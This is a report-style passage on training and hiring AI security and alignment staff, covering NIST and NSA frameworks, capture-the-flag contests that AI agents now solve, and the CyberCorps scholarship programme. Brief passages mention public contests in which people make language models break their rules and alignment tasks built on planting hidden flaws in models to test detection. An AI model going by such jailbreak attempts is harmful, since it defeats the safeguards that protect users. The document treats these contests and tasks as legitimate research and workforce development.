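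Some certificates are unsuitable for beginners. ISC2's best-known certificate, the CISSP, requires five years of paid experience, so an employer who demands it for a junior job excludes the people the job is meant for. Employers may be under increasing pressure to ask for experience. Junior cybersecurity roles in the G7 countries grew by 5.9 percent while senior ones grew by 65 percent, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). In a related survey by Cisco, the networking company, employers said the skills hardest to find in junior candidates were hands-on experience with AI agents and technical depth in security. Passing a written exam is weak evidence that a candidate has either.

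### Adding AI to the frameworks

Colleges got a detailed description of AI security before employers did. In September 2024, a project backed by NSF and the National Security Agency (NSA) finished two programs of study, Security of AI and AI for Cybersecurity. Each program divides what students should learn into knowledge units, which are blocks of related topics that a college can teach in one course or several. Security of AI students might learn how an attacker corrupts a model's training data, while AI for Cybersecurity students might train a model to spot intruders on a network. NSF credits part of the success of American cybersecurity education to the NSA's older knowledge units, which reviewers use to validate cybersecurity degrees. The two new subjects are now the core of CyberAICorps students' courses.

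The NICE Framework followed more slowly. NIST created a competency area for AI security in March 2024 with only a title and a description, and added 70 knowledge and 20 skill statements in December 2025. It wrote 38 of these 90 statements from scratch and took the other 52 from its existing cybersecurity list. This overlap supports the idea that experienced security staff could retrain fairly quickly. The new area covers the secure use of AI, so it is of little use to alignment researchers.

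Because a competency area has no tasks, an agency can't use it to code a job. NIST also plans to add AI to the work roles, including tasks for protecting AI systems and for using AI in defense, according to NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*. The April 2026 version still had no separate AI role. Without codes for AI jobs, NSF had to estimate how many federal employees worked on AI from job series, the tasks typical of each occupation and social media profiles. Its estimate was "at least 10,000".

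The Defense Department has job codes for AI work, but it has had trouble identifying the people who do that work. CSET (2023), a policy research center at Georgetown University, interviewed people across the department and found that the military services defined and labeled digital specialists inconsistently. GAO recommended that the department set a timeline for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department partially agreed and has since planned to code the relevant positions, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

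Two efforts from late 2026 took different approaches. According to Poireault, ISC2's Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition will not write a new framework and hopes to have its hiring guides ready by spring 2027. Relying on guides may be quicker than NIST's process. However, ISC2 is also developing an AI security certificate and would benefit if the guides recommended it.

Gorak announced in November 2026 that the Pentagon would require training for all of its cybersecurity roles to include AI, as the department tries to fill 24,000 vacancies in a workforce of about 240,000. His example of a timed test suggests that much of this training will cover the use of AI tools. It could make 79 kinds of specialist faster at their jobs without teaching many of them how to protect an AI model.

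### Two role descriptions

Writing out two roles shows how well this format would suit AI safety. The first is an engineer who protects a model's parameters. The lifetimes in both tables are rough guesses.

| Statement | Kind | Likely to stay valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a record of every copy of the parameters, including those saved during training | Task | Ten years or more |
| Decide which staff and machines can read each copy, and withdraw access nobody uses | Task | Ten years or more |
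| Set and review a limit on how much data can leave the servers that hold a copy | Task | Ten years or more |
| Organize exercises in which colleagues try to steal a copy | Task | Ten years or more |
| Knowledge of how attackers bribe, pressure or impersonate staff | Knowledge | Ten years or more |
| Knowledge of chips that keep data encrypted while a program uses it | Knowledge | Two or three years |
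| Skill in restricting AI agents that work inside the company with the same access as staff | Skill | A year or less |

The third task deliberately gives no number for the limit, because the number would be wrong within months, while the task stays the same. Suppose the parameters fill one terabyte and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, so a thief would need 100 days to copy them. If researchers then find a way to compress the parameters to a quarter of that size with little loss of quality, the thief needs only 25 days, and the limit has to fall to 2.5 gigabytes a day to give the same protection.

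The second role is an alignment researcher.

| Statement | Kind | Likely to stay valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a concern about a model's behavior into a prediction that an experiment could disprove | Task | Ten years or more |
| Report the conditions under which a method fails | Task | Ten years or more |
| Train models with a known flaw and measure whether a detection method finds it | Task | Two or three years |
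| Knowledge of statistics and experimental design | Knowledge | Ten years or more |
| Knowledge of how developers currently train their most capable models | Knowledge | A year or less |
| Skill in directing AI agents that run experiments, and in catching their mistakes | Skill | A year or less |
| Skill in choosing questions worth studying | Skill | Ten years or more |

Five of the engineer's seven statements should last, and most of those are specific to the job. Four of the alignment researcher's statements should also last, but they would fit almost any experimental scientist. The statements that distinguish alignment from other research will go out of date. The last skill is probably the most important, but NIST would probably delete it as overly broad, as it did with "Skill in allocating resources". Narrowing it to particular questions would make it testable, but experts disagree about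 which questions to use.

A framework could therefore standardize most of the engineer's role and leave the chips, the agents and the size of the limit to a dated appendix that employers revise every few months. For the alignment researcher, it could standardize the title, the purpose and the general research skills. An employer would learn more about a candidate from a work sample than from the rest of the list. For example, it could give candidates two days to find a flaw planted in a model and explain how confident they are.

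### Whether AI safety needs a framework now

The case for writing a work role is strongest in AI security. Employers advertise thousands of AI security jobs but describe them inconsistently, and more than half of NIST's statements already existed. A work role with tasks would let agencies count the people who protect models and let colleges check whether Security of AI prepares students for those jobs. A public definition would also be useful before a certificate provider's syllabus becomes the default. NIST could add such a role to the NICE Framework with little effort.

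One argument against it is that if NIST took another 21 months to write an alignment role, some of the statements in the table above would be out of date before anyone could use them. Another is that employers can use a role description to exclude people. The Defense Department took 18 years to move away from its certificate rules, and an alignment team that required a list of approved qualifications could easily turn away a physicist or philosopher with unusual ideas. There is also little evidence that such lists work. Yocam and colleagues, who propose a framework themselves, acknowledge that people in their field assert frameworks first and validate them later, "if at all".

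The useful level of detail also depends on the size of the field. The NICE Framework has about 2,200 statements, or two for every person in McAleese's count of the AI safety workforce. Alignment employers are few enough to agree on the basics directly. Six or eight role names, each with a one-sentence definition, would make vacancies comparable across employers in a survey, and they could be revised once a year. Employers would have more reason to write detailed descriptions once they were hiring hundreds of people a year whom nobody in the field had worked with.

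## Finding talent through competitions

Employers that judge candidates by work samples still need to find the candidates. In cybersecurity, capture-the-flag contests are a cheap way to test thousands of strangers at once. Players solve technical puzzles, or attack and defend systems, to find hidden strings of text. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US government to make contests a formal part of its workforce programs.

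A single competition can attract beginners, teach them or identify very talented people, but it rarely does all three well, as supporters expect. A puzzle hard enough to rank the best hundred players in a country will make most fifteen-year-olds give up. A funder therefore has to decide which of these goals to pay for before choosing a format.

### How the main contests work

Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF is a competition mainly for school pupils, made up of independent puzzles worth different numbers of points. A pupil might decrypt a badly encrypted message and submit the hidden text, which a computer marks instantly. Because marking is automatic, extra entrants cost almost nothing. About 15,000 people registered in 2021, according to *U.S. High School Cybersecurity Competitions* (Goode, Crawford and Back, 2022). The main contest lasts two weeks each spring and a practice site stays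 open all year, which suits beginners.

CyberPatriot, the largest American contest for schools, is closer to a cybersecurity job. Each team of up to six pupils receives a virtual computer with security faults, such as weak passwords and malicious programs, and earns points for fixing them while keeping essential services running. Teams play six-hour rounds about once a month from October to February, and the best go to a national final. Nearly 5,000 teams registered for the 2025–26 season, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *AFA Announces CyberPatriot 18 National Finalists*.

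University students can enter the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which they protect a network while professionals who volunteer as attackers try to break in. One of these volunteers, in TechRadar's *How cyber competitions are launching the next generation of our workforce*, describes simulated breaches as the real test of a defender. Anand et al. (2023) used the competition to check whether students were learning what their degree programs promised, partly because teams have to communicate to do well.

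Open contests for experts, such as the qualifying round for the DEF CON hacker conference, use much harder puzzles. In some finals, teams defend their own services while breaking into everyone else's. US Cyber Games picks a national team and runs a five-month training program for already skilled players who hope to join the team. The 2026 participants completed nearly 900 hours of training between them.

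### Whether contests lead to careers

The most detailed career evidence comes from CyberPatriot. After the 2016–17 season, its organizers asked participants how likely they were to pursue education or a career in cybersecurity, and how likely they had been before taking part. In *Assessing and Expanding Extracurricular Cybersecurity Youth Activities' Impact on Career Interest*, Dunn (2018) analyzed 1,895 answers, from roughly one in seven registered pupils. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average likelihood rose from 2.24 to 3.05, and the share who answered "very likely" rose from 9 to 32 percent. Girls started lower than boys but gained more (0.99 points compared with 0.75).

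These changes are large, but respondents gave both numbers after the season, and someone who has just enjoyed months of competing may underrate how keen they were at the start. The participants were not typical teenagers either, since on average they rated their earlier likelihood of going into science, technology, engineering or mathematics at 3.16 out of 4. Dunn had no comparison group, so we can't tell from these data whether CyberPatriot made pupils keener on computing or they would have become keener anyway.

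Dunn also compared 61 people's answers to a 2015 survey with their answers to an alumni survey a year later. Of the 17 who had called themselves "very likely" to pursue cybersecurity, 13 were doing so or still planned to. That is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and people who answer a second survey are probably the more committed ones.

Published figures on how many alumni study cybersecurity vary widely. In the 2016 alumni survey, 59 percent of those in higher education were studying cybersecurity or computer science. Goode and colleagues cite a later survey in which 502 of 3,242 current and former participants, or 15 percent, were studying cybersecurity at college or had a degree in it. The first figure counts computer science students and excludes anyone not in higher education, while the second is a share of a group that includes children still at school.

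Evidence from the National Cyber League, a contest for college students, is weaker. In *Confidence and Capability*, the league's commissioner, Zeichick (2025), surveyed former players. Zeichick received answers from 47 of the 6,013 recent graduates emailed and 34 of the 62 alumni contacted because they already worked in cybersecurity. Respondents rated the league highly for motivating them, but two in five came from the group who had already succeeded. In the league's 2012 pilot season, the number of first-time competitors fell from 127 in the first of its three contests to 105 in the second and 70 in the third. The league may have run out of newcomers, or a bad first result may have put beginners off.

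Le, Dinh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Flag*, consider it settled that contests work in schools and ask only how to run them. That seems premature. Dunn's respondents rated their knowledge of cybersecurity at 2.43 out of 5 before CyberPatriot and 3.76 after it, though nobody tested them. They probably learned a good deal over a season of practice, but the survey can't show whether they learned more than they would have in a course of the same length.

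### Who stays away, and what scores leave out

In 2021, 11,000 high school students took part in CyberPatriot, about 0.07 percent of all American high school students, whereas 57 percent play a team sport. The winners come from an even narrower group. Goode and colleagues studied 24 schools that did best in CyberPatriot and picoCTF. The median household income in their counties was about $80,000, against $63,000 nationally. At the 18 public schools among them, half of the pupils took college-level Advanced Placement courses, compared with an estimated 17 percent nationally. Few of the schools were in the Midwest or in rural areas.

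Interviews with 12 coaches and teachers suggest a cheaper remedy than new computing courses. Most thought that earlier classes helped but weren't necessary, and one had coached middle school teams to national titles without any cybersecurity classes. Pupils did need an adult to guide them. This is a substantial commitment for the adult too, since teams in the National Museum of the United States Air Force's *Cyber Patriot* program usually meet on two Saturdays a month from July to February. A funder looking for overlooked talent should probably pay for mentors before prizes. If more schools ask for a mentor than the funder can pay for, choosing among them by lottery would also create the comparison group that Dunn lacked.

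Girls made up 26.5 percent of respondents for CyberPatriot in 2021 and 16 percent of picoCTF's registrants. CyberPatriot's share compares well with the profession's. Dunn and Merkle (2018), in *Assessing the Impact of a National Cybersecurity Competition on Students' Career Interests*, cite a finding that only 11 percent of cybersecurity professionals were women. CyberPatriot charges no fee to all-female teams, but the format of a competition may matter more than the fee. In two studies cited by Le and colleagues, girls and women expressed significantly more intention to pursue cybersecurity after participants worked together with guidance.

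Contests also leave much of what employers need untested. Players know that every puzzle has a solution, that somebody planted it and that speed wins, but a network analyst investigating an alert can't count on any of this. CyberPatriot and the collegiate competition are closer to this work than puzzle contests because teams have to keep a system running while they secure it.

A good score reflects more than practice at contests, however. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a 24-hour contest on a university campus. Eight of the ten highest-scoring individuals had entered two or fewer contests before, and nearly all of those eight reported at least intermediate knowledge of cybersecurity. They had evidently learned it elsewhere, which supports using contests to find able people more than it supports using them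 to train people.

### What AI agents can now solve

Tang and colleagues also gave four AI agents the same 17 newly written puzzles as the human teams in the campus contest. AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan, run commands and react to the results. The best agent earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second, in about four hours of running time and at a cost of less than $100.

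The agent's developers then returned to the five puzzles it had failed and gave it occasional help. In one case, it kept trying to open a program that needed a screen on a machine without one, until a person told it to read the code instead. The developers solved two more puzzles this way and reached 5,700 points, enough for first place. The test favored human help, because the helpers knew their own agent and where it had gone wrong. However, the agent's best model was from 2025, so its unaided score probably underestimates what agents can do now.

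AI has also done well in other contests. Alias Robotics entered its agent in five contest circuits in 2025, one of them with 8,129 teams, and it came first in several. Its developers, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), argue in *Cybersecurity AI* that puzzle contests have become a solved game and that organizers should move to formats where teams attack and defend. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but researchers with no agent to sell have reported much the same. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, report that the top team at Insomni'hack, a contest in Switzerland, solved 27 of 30 challenges with AI. Of the other three, one involved about eight gigabytes of data, one ran on a physical games console, and one required players to manipulate the organizers in person.

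Organizers can easily fall behind advances in AI. Before a university contest for beginners, the organizers told Macaulay and colleagues that language models were not much help and that the contest needed no rule about them. The researchers' experimental agent then solved twenty of the challenges in under ten minutes. Macaulay and colleagues also listed kinds of puzzle that agents still failed in mid-2026, such as advanced cryptography, but expected the list to shrink. Models have improved considerably since.

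### How people use AI in a contest

Tang and colleagues gave 41 of the 95 competitors an AI assistant and recorded 2,299 messages. Beforehand, 80 percent of them expected to work with it by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle with an instruction such as "solve this". Players rejected fewer than 1 percent of the commands it suggested and typically returned with the output within 23 seconds. The person who wrote the puzzles reviewed some of the logs and thought these players were mostly passing messages between the AI and the computer.

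Experience with AI partly made up for a lack of security knowledge. Among players who reported little security knowledge but much experience with AI, 64 percent reached medium or high scores. Among those with neither, 85 percent solved one puzzle or none. Players rated their own knowledge and experience, and the groups were small.

AI can make a contest possible for a determined beginner. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one novice, who was also one of the researchers, through five challenges from an Austrian national contest. Using an AI agent, the novice solved four but spent ten hours on the fifth without solving it. The novice usually needed more attempts than the 29 survey respondents who had tried the same contest, for instance 19 against an average of about 4 on one challenge. The novice had about six years of experience running computer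 systems, so the case is better evidence about retraining IT staff than about school pupils.

Whether people learn from AI depends heavily on how they use it. One player in the campus contest, with no security background, kept asking the assistant to explain things and finished second among the complete beginners. By contrast, an experienced player told Macaulay and colleagues that they had meant to learn cryptography but didn't bother once they found that the model could do it all. At an event for younger entrants, organizers supplied a model that would explain concepts but not solve challenges. Many teams tried to make it solve the challenges anyway, failed and lost interest.

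Some organizers have built contests around AI from the start. Xi, Shao and colleagues ran one as part of CSAW, a student-run security event, and describe it in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026). Teams had to use language models but could choose how much of each puzzle to leave to them. The 2025 results for the main track of 16 puzzles were as follows.

| Way of working | Teams | Average solved | Range |
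|---|---|---|---|
| People directing a chatbot | 17 | 2.7 | 1 to 8 |
| Agent working alone | 2 | 5.5 | 5 to 6 |
| Mixture of both | 3 | 7.7 | 5 to 9 |

Teams that automated more tended to produce more solutions, but five teams are too few to establish much. Teams also chose their own methods, and those that could build an agent were probably already stronger. Of the 75 teams that registered, only 38 took part and only 22 submitted valid work.

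### What a contest score is still worth

An online ranking quickly loses its value to recruiters once some entrants use AI agents. Suppose an employer interviews the top 50 finishers in a contest with 1,000 entrants, 50 of whom are exceptional. Without AI, perhaps 30 of the people interviewed would be exceptional. Now suppose 100 entrants use a strong agent and finish ahead of everyone else, in an order that depends mostly on luck. If exceptional people are no more likely than others to use an agent, the employer will meet only two or three of them. If half of the exceptional people use one, the employer will meet 12 or 13.

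Banning AI works best when everyone competes in one room. Organizers of the UK Cyber Team's final issued locked-down laptops on which players couldn't copy and paste. One competitor still reached an AI feature through a search page, which the organizers caught by inspecting network traffic. But players usually qualify for in-person finals through online rounds, where a ban is almost unenforceable. An honor system also needs a reward. KalmarCTF ran a separate scoreboard for people playing without AI but attached no prizes to it, so players had little reason to join it.

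RitzSec's organizers used a more practical method for an online event. They allowed limited AI use and, after the contest, banned about a hundred teams for having AI solve whole challenges. Teams in line for prizes had to write up their solutions, and the top teams had to discuss the hardest puzzles in interviews. The organizers also looked for invented flags, which models submit but people almost never do. They used solving times only to decide whom to examine more closely. Xi and colleagues went further and gave no points for a correct answer unless the team's chat logs or agent records showed how the team reached it.

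These checks take staff time, and they make the contest ranking a way of choosing whom to interview. The interview then supplies most of the evidence about a candidate. The ranking is still useful, because interviewing twenty people is much easier than interviewing a thousand.

Employers that let their staff use AI might prefer a contest that allows it. To measure how much a person adds, organizers could run a standard agent on the puzzles beforehand and give points only for those it fails to solve. By that measure, the people who helped the agent in the campus contest contributed 800 points (5,700 minus 4,900), or about 14 percent of the final score. Organizers would also have to limit spending, since Macaulay and colleagues report that one team used about $8,000 of AI credits at a single European event.

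Macaulay and colleagues recommend that organizers announce whether an event is for learning, ranking or both, and choose rules to match. Their three interviews are too few to represent players, but the advice follows from the arithmetic above. Organizers of a beginners' event can allow an AI tutor because nobody will use the scores for hiring, whereas a selection event needs supervision or interviews.

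### Contests in AI safety and AI security

The closest counterpart to cybersecurity competitions in AI safety is the research hackathon. Groups such as Apart Research, a nonprofit, invite teams to spend a weekend on a safety question and submit a short report, which judges score. Hackathons are cheap to run, open to people far from the main research centers, and a quick way for a physicist or a software engineer to find out whether they like the work. They are a weaker test of ability, because a weekend favors people who already have the tools set up, and an AI agent can now write most of a plausible report. An organizer who wants to identify talent should spend most of the judging time questioning the best teams about their results.

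Public red-teaming contests invite people to make a language model break its rules. Xi and colleagues cite HackAPrompt and an event at DEF CON, and note that such contests also produce collections of attacks for researchers to study. As in capture the flag, success in these contests is often easy to check, so thousands can take part. They attract patient people with an eye for odd behavior, including some with no technical training. But a successful attack doesn't show that the attacker understands why it worked or how to prevent it, and a security team needs people who understand both.

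The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, asked teams to build automated systems that find and repair software vulnerabilities under strict time limits. Software checked whether the repairs worked. AI help did not raise disputes about cheating, because the automated systems themselves competed. But as a talent program, the contest mostly attracted people who were already experts. The winning team in 2025 included researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities. The contest also rewarded using AI for security rather than protecting AI models, so its entrants would need some retraining to guard a model's parameters.

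Few figures exist on how many entrants in these events later took jobs in AI safety or AI security. An organizer could collect them cheaply by taking the full list of entrants a year later and looking up where each one works. Starting from the full list would give the share of entrants who found work, which Zeichick's survey could not do because it started partly from people with jobs and traced them back to the contest. Even a few hires would be informative in a field this size. If a hackathon with 200 entrants led to five hires, that would be only 2.5 percent of entrants but nearly half a percent of McAleese's count of the whole field, though some of the five would probably have entered the field anyway.

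### A fair task for alignment research

Capture the flag works because organizers hide the answer before the contest begins. Alignment contests can sometimes copy this by planting a flaw in a model, as in the work sample proposed for hiring. Suppose organizers give entrants ten models, tell them that four have a hidden flaw, and ask for the probability that each model is flawed. A standard way to mark such forecasts is

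score = average of (stated probability − truth)²

where truth is 1 for a flawed model and 0 for a sound one, and a lower score is better.

| Team's answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 40 percent for every model | 0.240 |
| Certain that three models are flawed (correctly) and that the other seven are sound | 0.100 |
| 95 percent for the same three models, 10 percent for the other seven | 0.088 |

The team in the last row found no more flaws than the team above it, but it wins because it allowed for the possibility that it had missed one. That habit matters when a company is deciding whether a model is safe to release. Organizers would still need to run an agent on the task first, for the same reason as in security contests.

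Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident during training, so a good score is only partial evidence that an entrant can find real ones. The competition task also doesn't test whether entrants can choose a question worth studying.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a more open contest in early 2022, asking for ways to make an AI system report what it knows even when a human can't check the answer. The organizers judged each proposal by looking for a situation in which it would fail. This gave entrants a clear standard without an answer key, because it is much easier to agree on a specific counterexample than on an idea's general merit. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 main prizes. Most proposals followed lines the organizers had already considered, so the contest was probably better at identifying people who could reason about the problem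 than at solving it.

Contests in which entrants choose their own questions need judges, but organizers can measure how far to trust them. Suppose 100 teams submit reports and two panels each choose the best ten without conferring. Panels that picked at random would agree on one report on average (10 × 10 ÷ 100). If they agree on seven, a prize is decent evidence of ability, but if they agree on only two, it mostly depends on which panel read the report, and an employer should ignore it. The second panel adds perhaps a few days of expert time, which is a lot in a field with so few experienced people, but it could read a sample of the reports instead of all of them.

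## Paying for study in return for government service

A contest can identify a talented student, but it doesn't pay for a degree, and the winner may prefer an industry salary to a government one. A scholarship with a service obligation addresses both problems by paying for the student's education and requiring them to work for an approved employer for a set time or repay the money. CyberCorps works this way, and NSF reports that 95 percent of the program's graduates found qualifying jobs. In 2025, however, the government froze much of its hiring, and hundreds of scholars could not find such jobs.

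### How CyberCorps works

NSF awards grants to universities that can show a strong program in the field, and the universities choose students on merit, regardless of financial need. Students must be US citizens or permanent residents and study full-time. They must also agree to a background investigation, because many government security jobs involve classified information.

A scholarship lasts up to three years. Under NSF's 2026 rules, it covers tuition and compulsory fees, plus a stipend of $27,000 a year for undergraduates or $37,000 for graduate students. Each student also gets $6,000 a year for costs such as books, a laptop, conferences and travel to job fairs. The university can request up to $12,000 more per student each year for staff and other expenses.

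Students also take summer internships, which a government organization has to pay for. After graduating, they must work in government for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. They have 18 months to start and five years to finish.

Agencies can hire scholars and make them permanent without the usual open competition, but no agency has to hire them. According to NSF's *FAQ*, scholars must find their own internships and jobs, although the program helps with job fairs, webinars and newsletters that list openings. The government's personnel office, OPM, reviews each job offer.

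The rules also set targets and limits for where graduates work. At least 70 percent should work in the executive branch of the federal government. Up to 20 percent may work for other public bodies, such as Congress, state and local governments, and federally funded research centers. Up to 10 percent may teach at a participating university. A job with a government contractor doesn't count as service.

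Students who fail academically or don't complete their service must repay the scholarship. If they don't repay it, the university converts it into a federal student loan, with interest from the date of the award. The loan shrinks in proportion to any service completed, so a person who works one of two required years owes about half. The university calculates and collects the debt, keeps at most 5 percent to cover collection costs, and sends the rest to the Treasury.

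NSF can postpone the obligation for further study, family or medical leave, or military duty, and can cancel it for death, permanent disability or extreme hardship. An NSF regulation sets out how to apply. NSF rarely cancels obligations. It reports releasing seven students fully and eleven partially between 2018 and 2025, with three requests still pending.

The Defense Department runs a parallel program, long known as the Cyber Scholarship Program, for students who will work there. The department also hires more CyberCorps graduates than any other part of the government.

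### Results to October 2025

By October 1, 2025, universities had awarded CyberCorps scholarships to 6,146 people, of whom 4,724 had found qualifying jobs after graduating. The Defense Department employed 1,970 of them, or 42 percent, including 846 at the NSA. Other federal departments and agencies employed 1,057, the Energy Department's laboratories employed 478, and state and local governments, research centers and similar bodies employed 1,203.

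Only 16 CyberCorps graduates, about 0.3 percent, became university teachers, though the rules allow up to 10 percent. The program has therefore done little to ease the shortage of teaching staff that holds back AI education. One likely reason is that only about 3.5 percent of recent graduates earned doctorates, which many teaching posts require.

Most scholars used to find work quickly. Of those who started their first job between 2015 and October 2025, more than four in five did so within six months of graduating. Scholars who graduated between 2020 and 2025 earned $84,587 a year on average.

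NSF gives the placement rate as 95.3 percent, which is 4,724 graduates with jobs out of 4,959 people. The other 235 are 170 who have to repay, 64 whom NSF released, and one who was still looking for a job. NSF left out another 410 graduates who were looking for a job and still had time left in their 18 months. Including them lowers the rate to 88 percent.

| Who counts | People | Share placed |
|---|---|---|
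| Graduates, leaving out the 410 still looking | 4,959 | 95.3% |
| All graduates | 5,369 | 88.0% |
| Everyone who has left university, including those who didn't graduate | 5,525 | 85.5% |

Elsewhere in the same report, NSF counts 5,341 graduates, which would make the rate for all graduates 88.4 percent. Several rows for recent intakes don't add up either, so the totals are more reliable than the rate for any one year.

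NSF has a reasonable argument for leaving out people who are still looking, because someone who graduated in May and is still looking in October may yet find a job. If all 410 eventually found qualifying jobs, the rate for all graduates would rise to 95.6 percent. But 410 is far more than the roughly 150 who would still be looking at the start of October if about 400 scholars graduated each spring and found work at the pace of the previous decade.

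NSF's method also delays the effect of a hiring freeze on the rate. If no agency had hired any graduates in the following year, NSF would have left the new graduates out of the calculation, and the rate would have stayed at 95.3 percent until their 18 months ran out. Extending the deadline would keep the rate high for even longer. The number of graduates still looking, or the share with a job six months after graduation, would give funders an earlier warning.

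### The hiring freeze

Attendance at the annual job fair in Washington was a small warning sign in January 2025. The fair drew 946 students and 338 agency representatives, compared with 835 and 426 the year before, so the number of students per representative rose from about 2.0 to 2.8.

In February 2025, scholars began to receive notices canceling job offers from agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes*. Some of the managers who had trained them as interns also took offers to leave or lost their jobs. In July, program administrators advised scholars to "get creative" and look harder at state and local governments, where openings were also scarce. In August, they told universities that the following January's job fair was canceled.

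Replacement events did not help much. In CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*, participants said that some agencies at a September fair had no vacancies, and that most of the jobs others offered would not have counted toward their service. One person waited for hours in an agency's online queue before learning that it wasn't hiring.

A master's student at Indiana University who already owed more than $100,000 from an earlier degree told Route Fifty that the scholarship could add $150,000 to that debt. About 250 scholars organized to ask for relief. Some who spoke to CyberScoop proposed waiving repayment for people who couldn't find a job, or offering a scholarship only when there is already a job for the student to fill. Others thought the government should end the program. The Trump administration had separately proposed cutting the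 program's funding by 65 percent for fiscal 2026.

NSF paused new enrollment in the fall of 2025, which stopped new scholars from adding to the backlog. Universities enrolled 64 new scholars that year, compared with 477 in 2024. In the summer of 2025, 27 universities hired 76 of their own scholars for supervised research because internships were hard to find.

In early November 2025, during a government shutdown, OPM promised a "mass deferment" that would give graduates more time. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that no scholars had yet moved into repayment, presumably meaning only those caught by the freeze, because NSF's records already listed 293 people over the program's history as having to repay. It is unclear when the deferment took effect. It would temporarily protect graduates from debt but would not create jobs, and those who waited would compete with the next year's graduates.

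NSF resumed enrollment in January 2026, but hiring was still unreliable. CISA advertised summer internships of at least 12 weeks, open only to CyberCorps scholars, and at a virtual fair in February it told applicants to expect 100 places. In April it canceled all the internships because Congress had not funded its parent department, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*. For some applicants, this was the second disrupted year in a row.

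An OPM official told CyberScoop at the time that the office was confident it would place nearly all eligible participants within a couple of months. OPM does not appear to have published a count since, so it is unclear how many of the 410 are still looking.

Some signs suggest that federal hiring has picked up. In August, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that OPM wanted at least 33 percent of the government's external hires to be early in their careers. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reported that Tech Force, a separate two-year program, had brought in about 500 engineers by mid-November. It is unclear how many of them were CyberCorps scholars.

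The freeze may have done more lasting damage to the government's reputation as an employer. Newhouse (2026) reported in *OPM's federal hiring push runs up against young workers' waning interest* that by November 2026 the head of OPM and the transportation secretary were urging students at a Texas university to consider federal careers. A year earlier, a former White House official had predicted to Route Fifty that professors would hesitate to nominate students for CyberCorps if they saw previous nominees end up in debt. The program depends on professors to recruit students, and rebuilding their trust may take longer than bringing back job fairs.

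### CyberAICorps

The program that reopened in February 2026 as CyberAICorps still pays for study in return for government service, but it changed what students learn. In each scholarship application, a university must choose between training cybersecurity students to use AI and training AI students to protect AI systems. The second option is closer to what AI safety needs, since its graduates could protect a model's parameters.

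NSF planned to fund up to 25 projects a year, with scholarship awards of up to $2.5 million each. It also offers grants of up to $500,000 for new courses and teacher training. NSF announced the first awards on July 28, 2026. Fourteen awards that each paid for 11 students would support about 150 scholars, far fewer than the 477 who enrolled in 2024. However, universities with older grants can still take on students.

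The rules for those older grants also changed in the spring of 2026. OPM and NSF emailed universities that they now had to describe how each new scholar enrolled under the old program would develop skills in both AI and cybersecurity. The change applied immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline*. A university that had won its grant under the old rules might therefore have to find AI teaching it hadn't planned for.

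The requirement covered only incoming students. OPM and NSF justified it by arguing that students enrolling now would be unemployable in two or three years without a strong background in AI. If that is right, scholars who were already halfway through their degrees also have a problem, because they will be applying for many of the same jobs with less AI training. A short AI course for current scholars, paid for from their $6,000 annual allowances, would be a cheap way to help them.

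The same email suspended the 70/20/10 split because OPM and NSF accepted that placing 70 percent of graduates in federal jobs wasn't realistic in the near term. The suspension leaves graduates freer to accept offers from state governments and research centers.

CyberCorps still has little to do with alignment, with some exceptions. It is funding researchers at three universities to develop six courses on AI and cybersecurity, including one called "AI Alignment for Safe Downstream Applications". The job titles that scholars list include "Associate AI Security Researcher".

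### The cost of a year of service

Under one of the new awards, Michigan Technological University will receive $1.9 million for 11 two-year scholarships, or about $173,000 per student (Fournier, 2026, *Michigan Technological University receives $1.9 million NSF award*). Each student owes two years of service, so the government pays an estimated $86,000 for each year of service.

The table gives a rough breakdown of that $86,000 based on NSF's rules, assuming that all 11 are graduate students and that the university requested the maximum for its other costs.

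| Cost per student per year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stipend | $37,000 |
| Allowance for books, travel and training | $6,000 |
| University staff and other costs | $12,000 |
| Remainder, for tuition and fees | about $31,400 |
| Total | about $86,400 |

The employer also pays a salary, which averaged $87,539 for CyberCorps graduates with master's degrees. The government would therefore spend about $174,000 on scholarship and salary for each year of required service, roughly twice the salary alone. If only 88 percent of scholars served and the others repaid nothing, the scholarship cost would rise to $98,000 per year of service. If every scholar served and stayed for four years instead of two, it would fall to $43,000, so the value of the program depends heavily on how many stay after their obligation ends.

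A plausible estimate of funded entry-level vacancies in AI safety would support 19 newcomers. Paying for their degrees would cost $3.3 million at Michigan Tech's price, compared with $1.1 million at $60,000 per degree.

A charity that funds AI safety can usually set salaries as it likes, unlike most federal agencies. For the cost of the scholarship, it could instead pay someone who is already qualified $86,000 a year on top of the normal salary. The scholarship is the better choice if there are too few qualified people, or if capable students can't afford the degree. If qualified people exist but work elsewhere, higher pay would bring them in two years sooner.

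Britain's CyberFirst costs far less than CyberCorps, at £4,000 a year per student, yet 87 percent of its early graduates went into cybersecurity, close to CyberCorps's 88 percent. The two figures measure different things, because the British graduates could join private companies. Students who choose either scheme are also probably already interested in the field. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the American money pays for government service and that a smaller grant may be enough to bring students into the field.

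### Which employers should count

A service obligation for AI safety could copy most of CyberCorps's rules, but the rule on which employers qualify would be an immediate problem because most alignment researchers work outside government.

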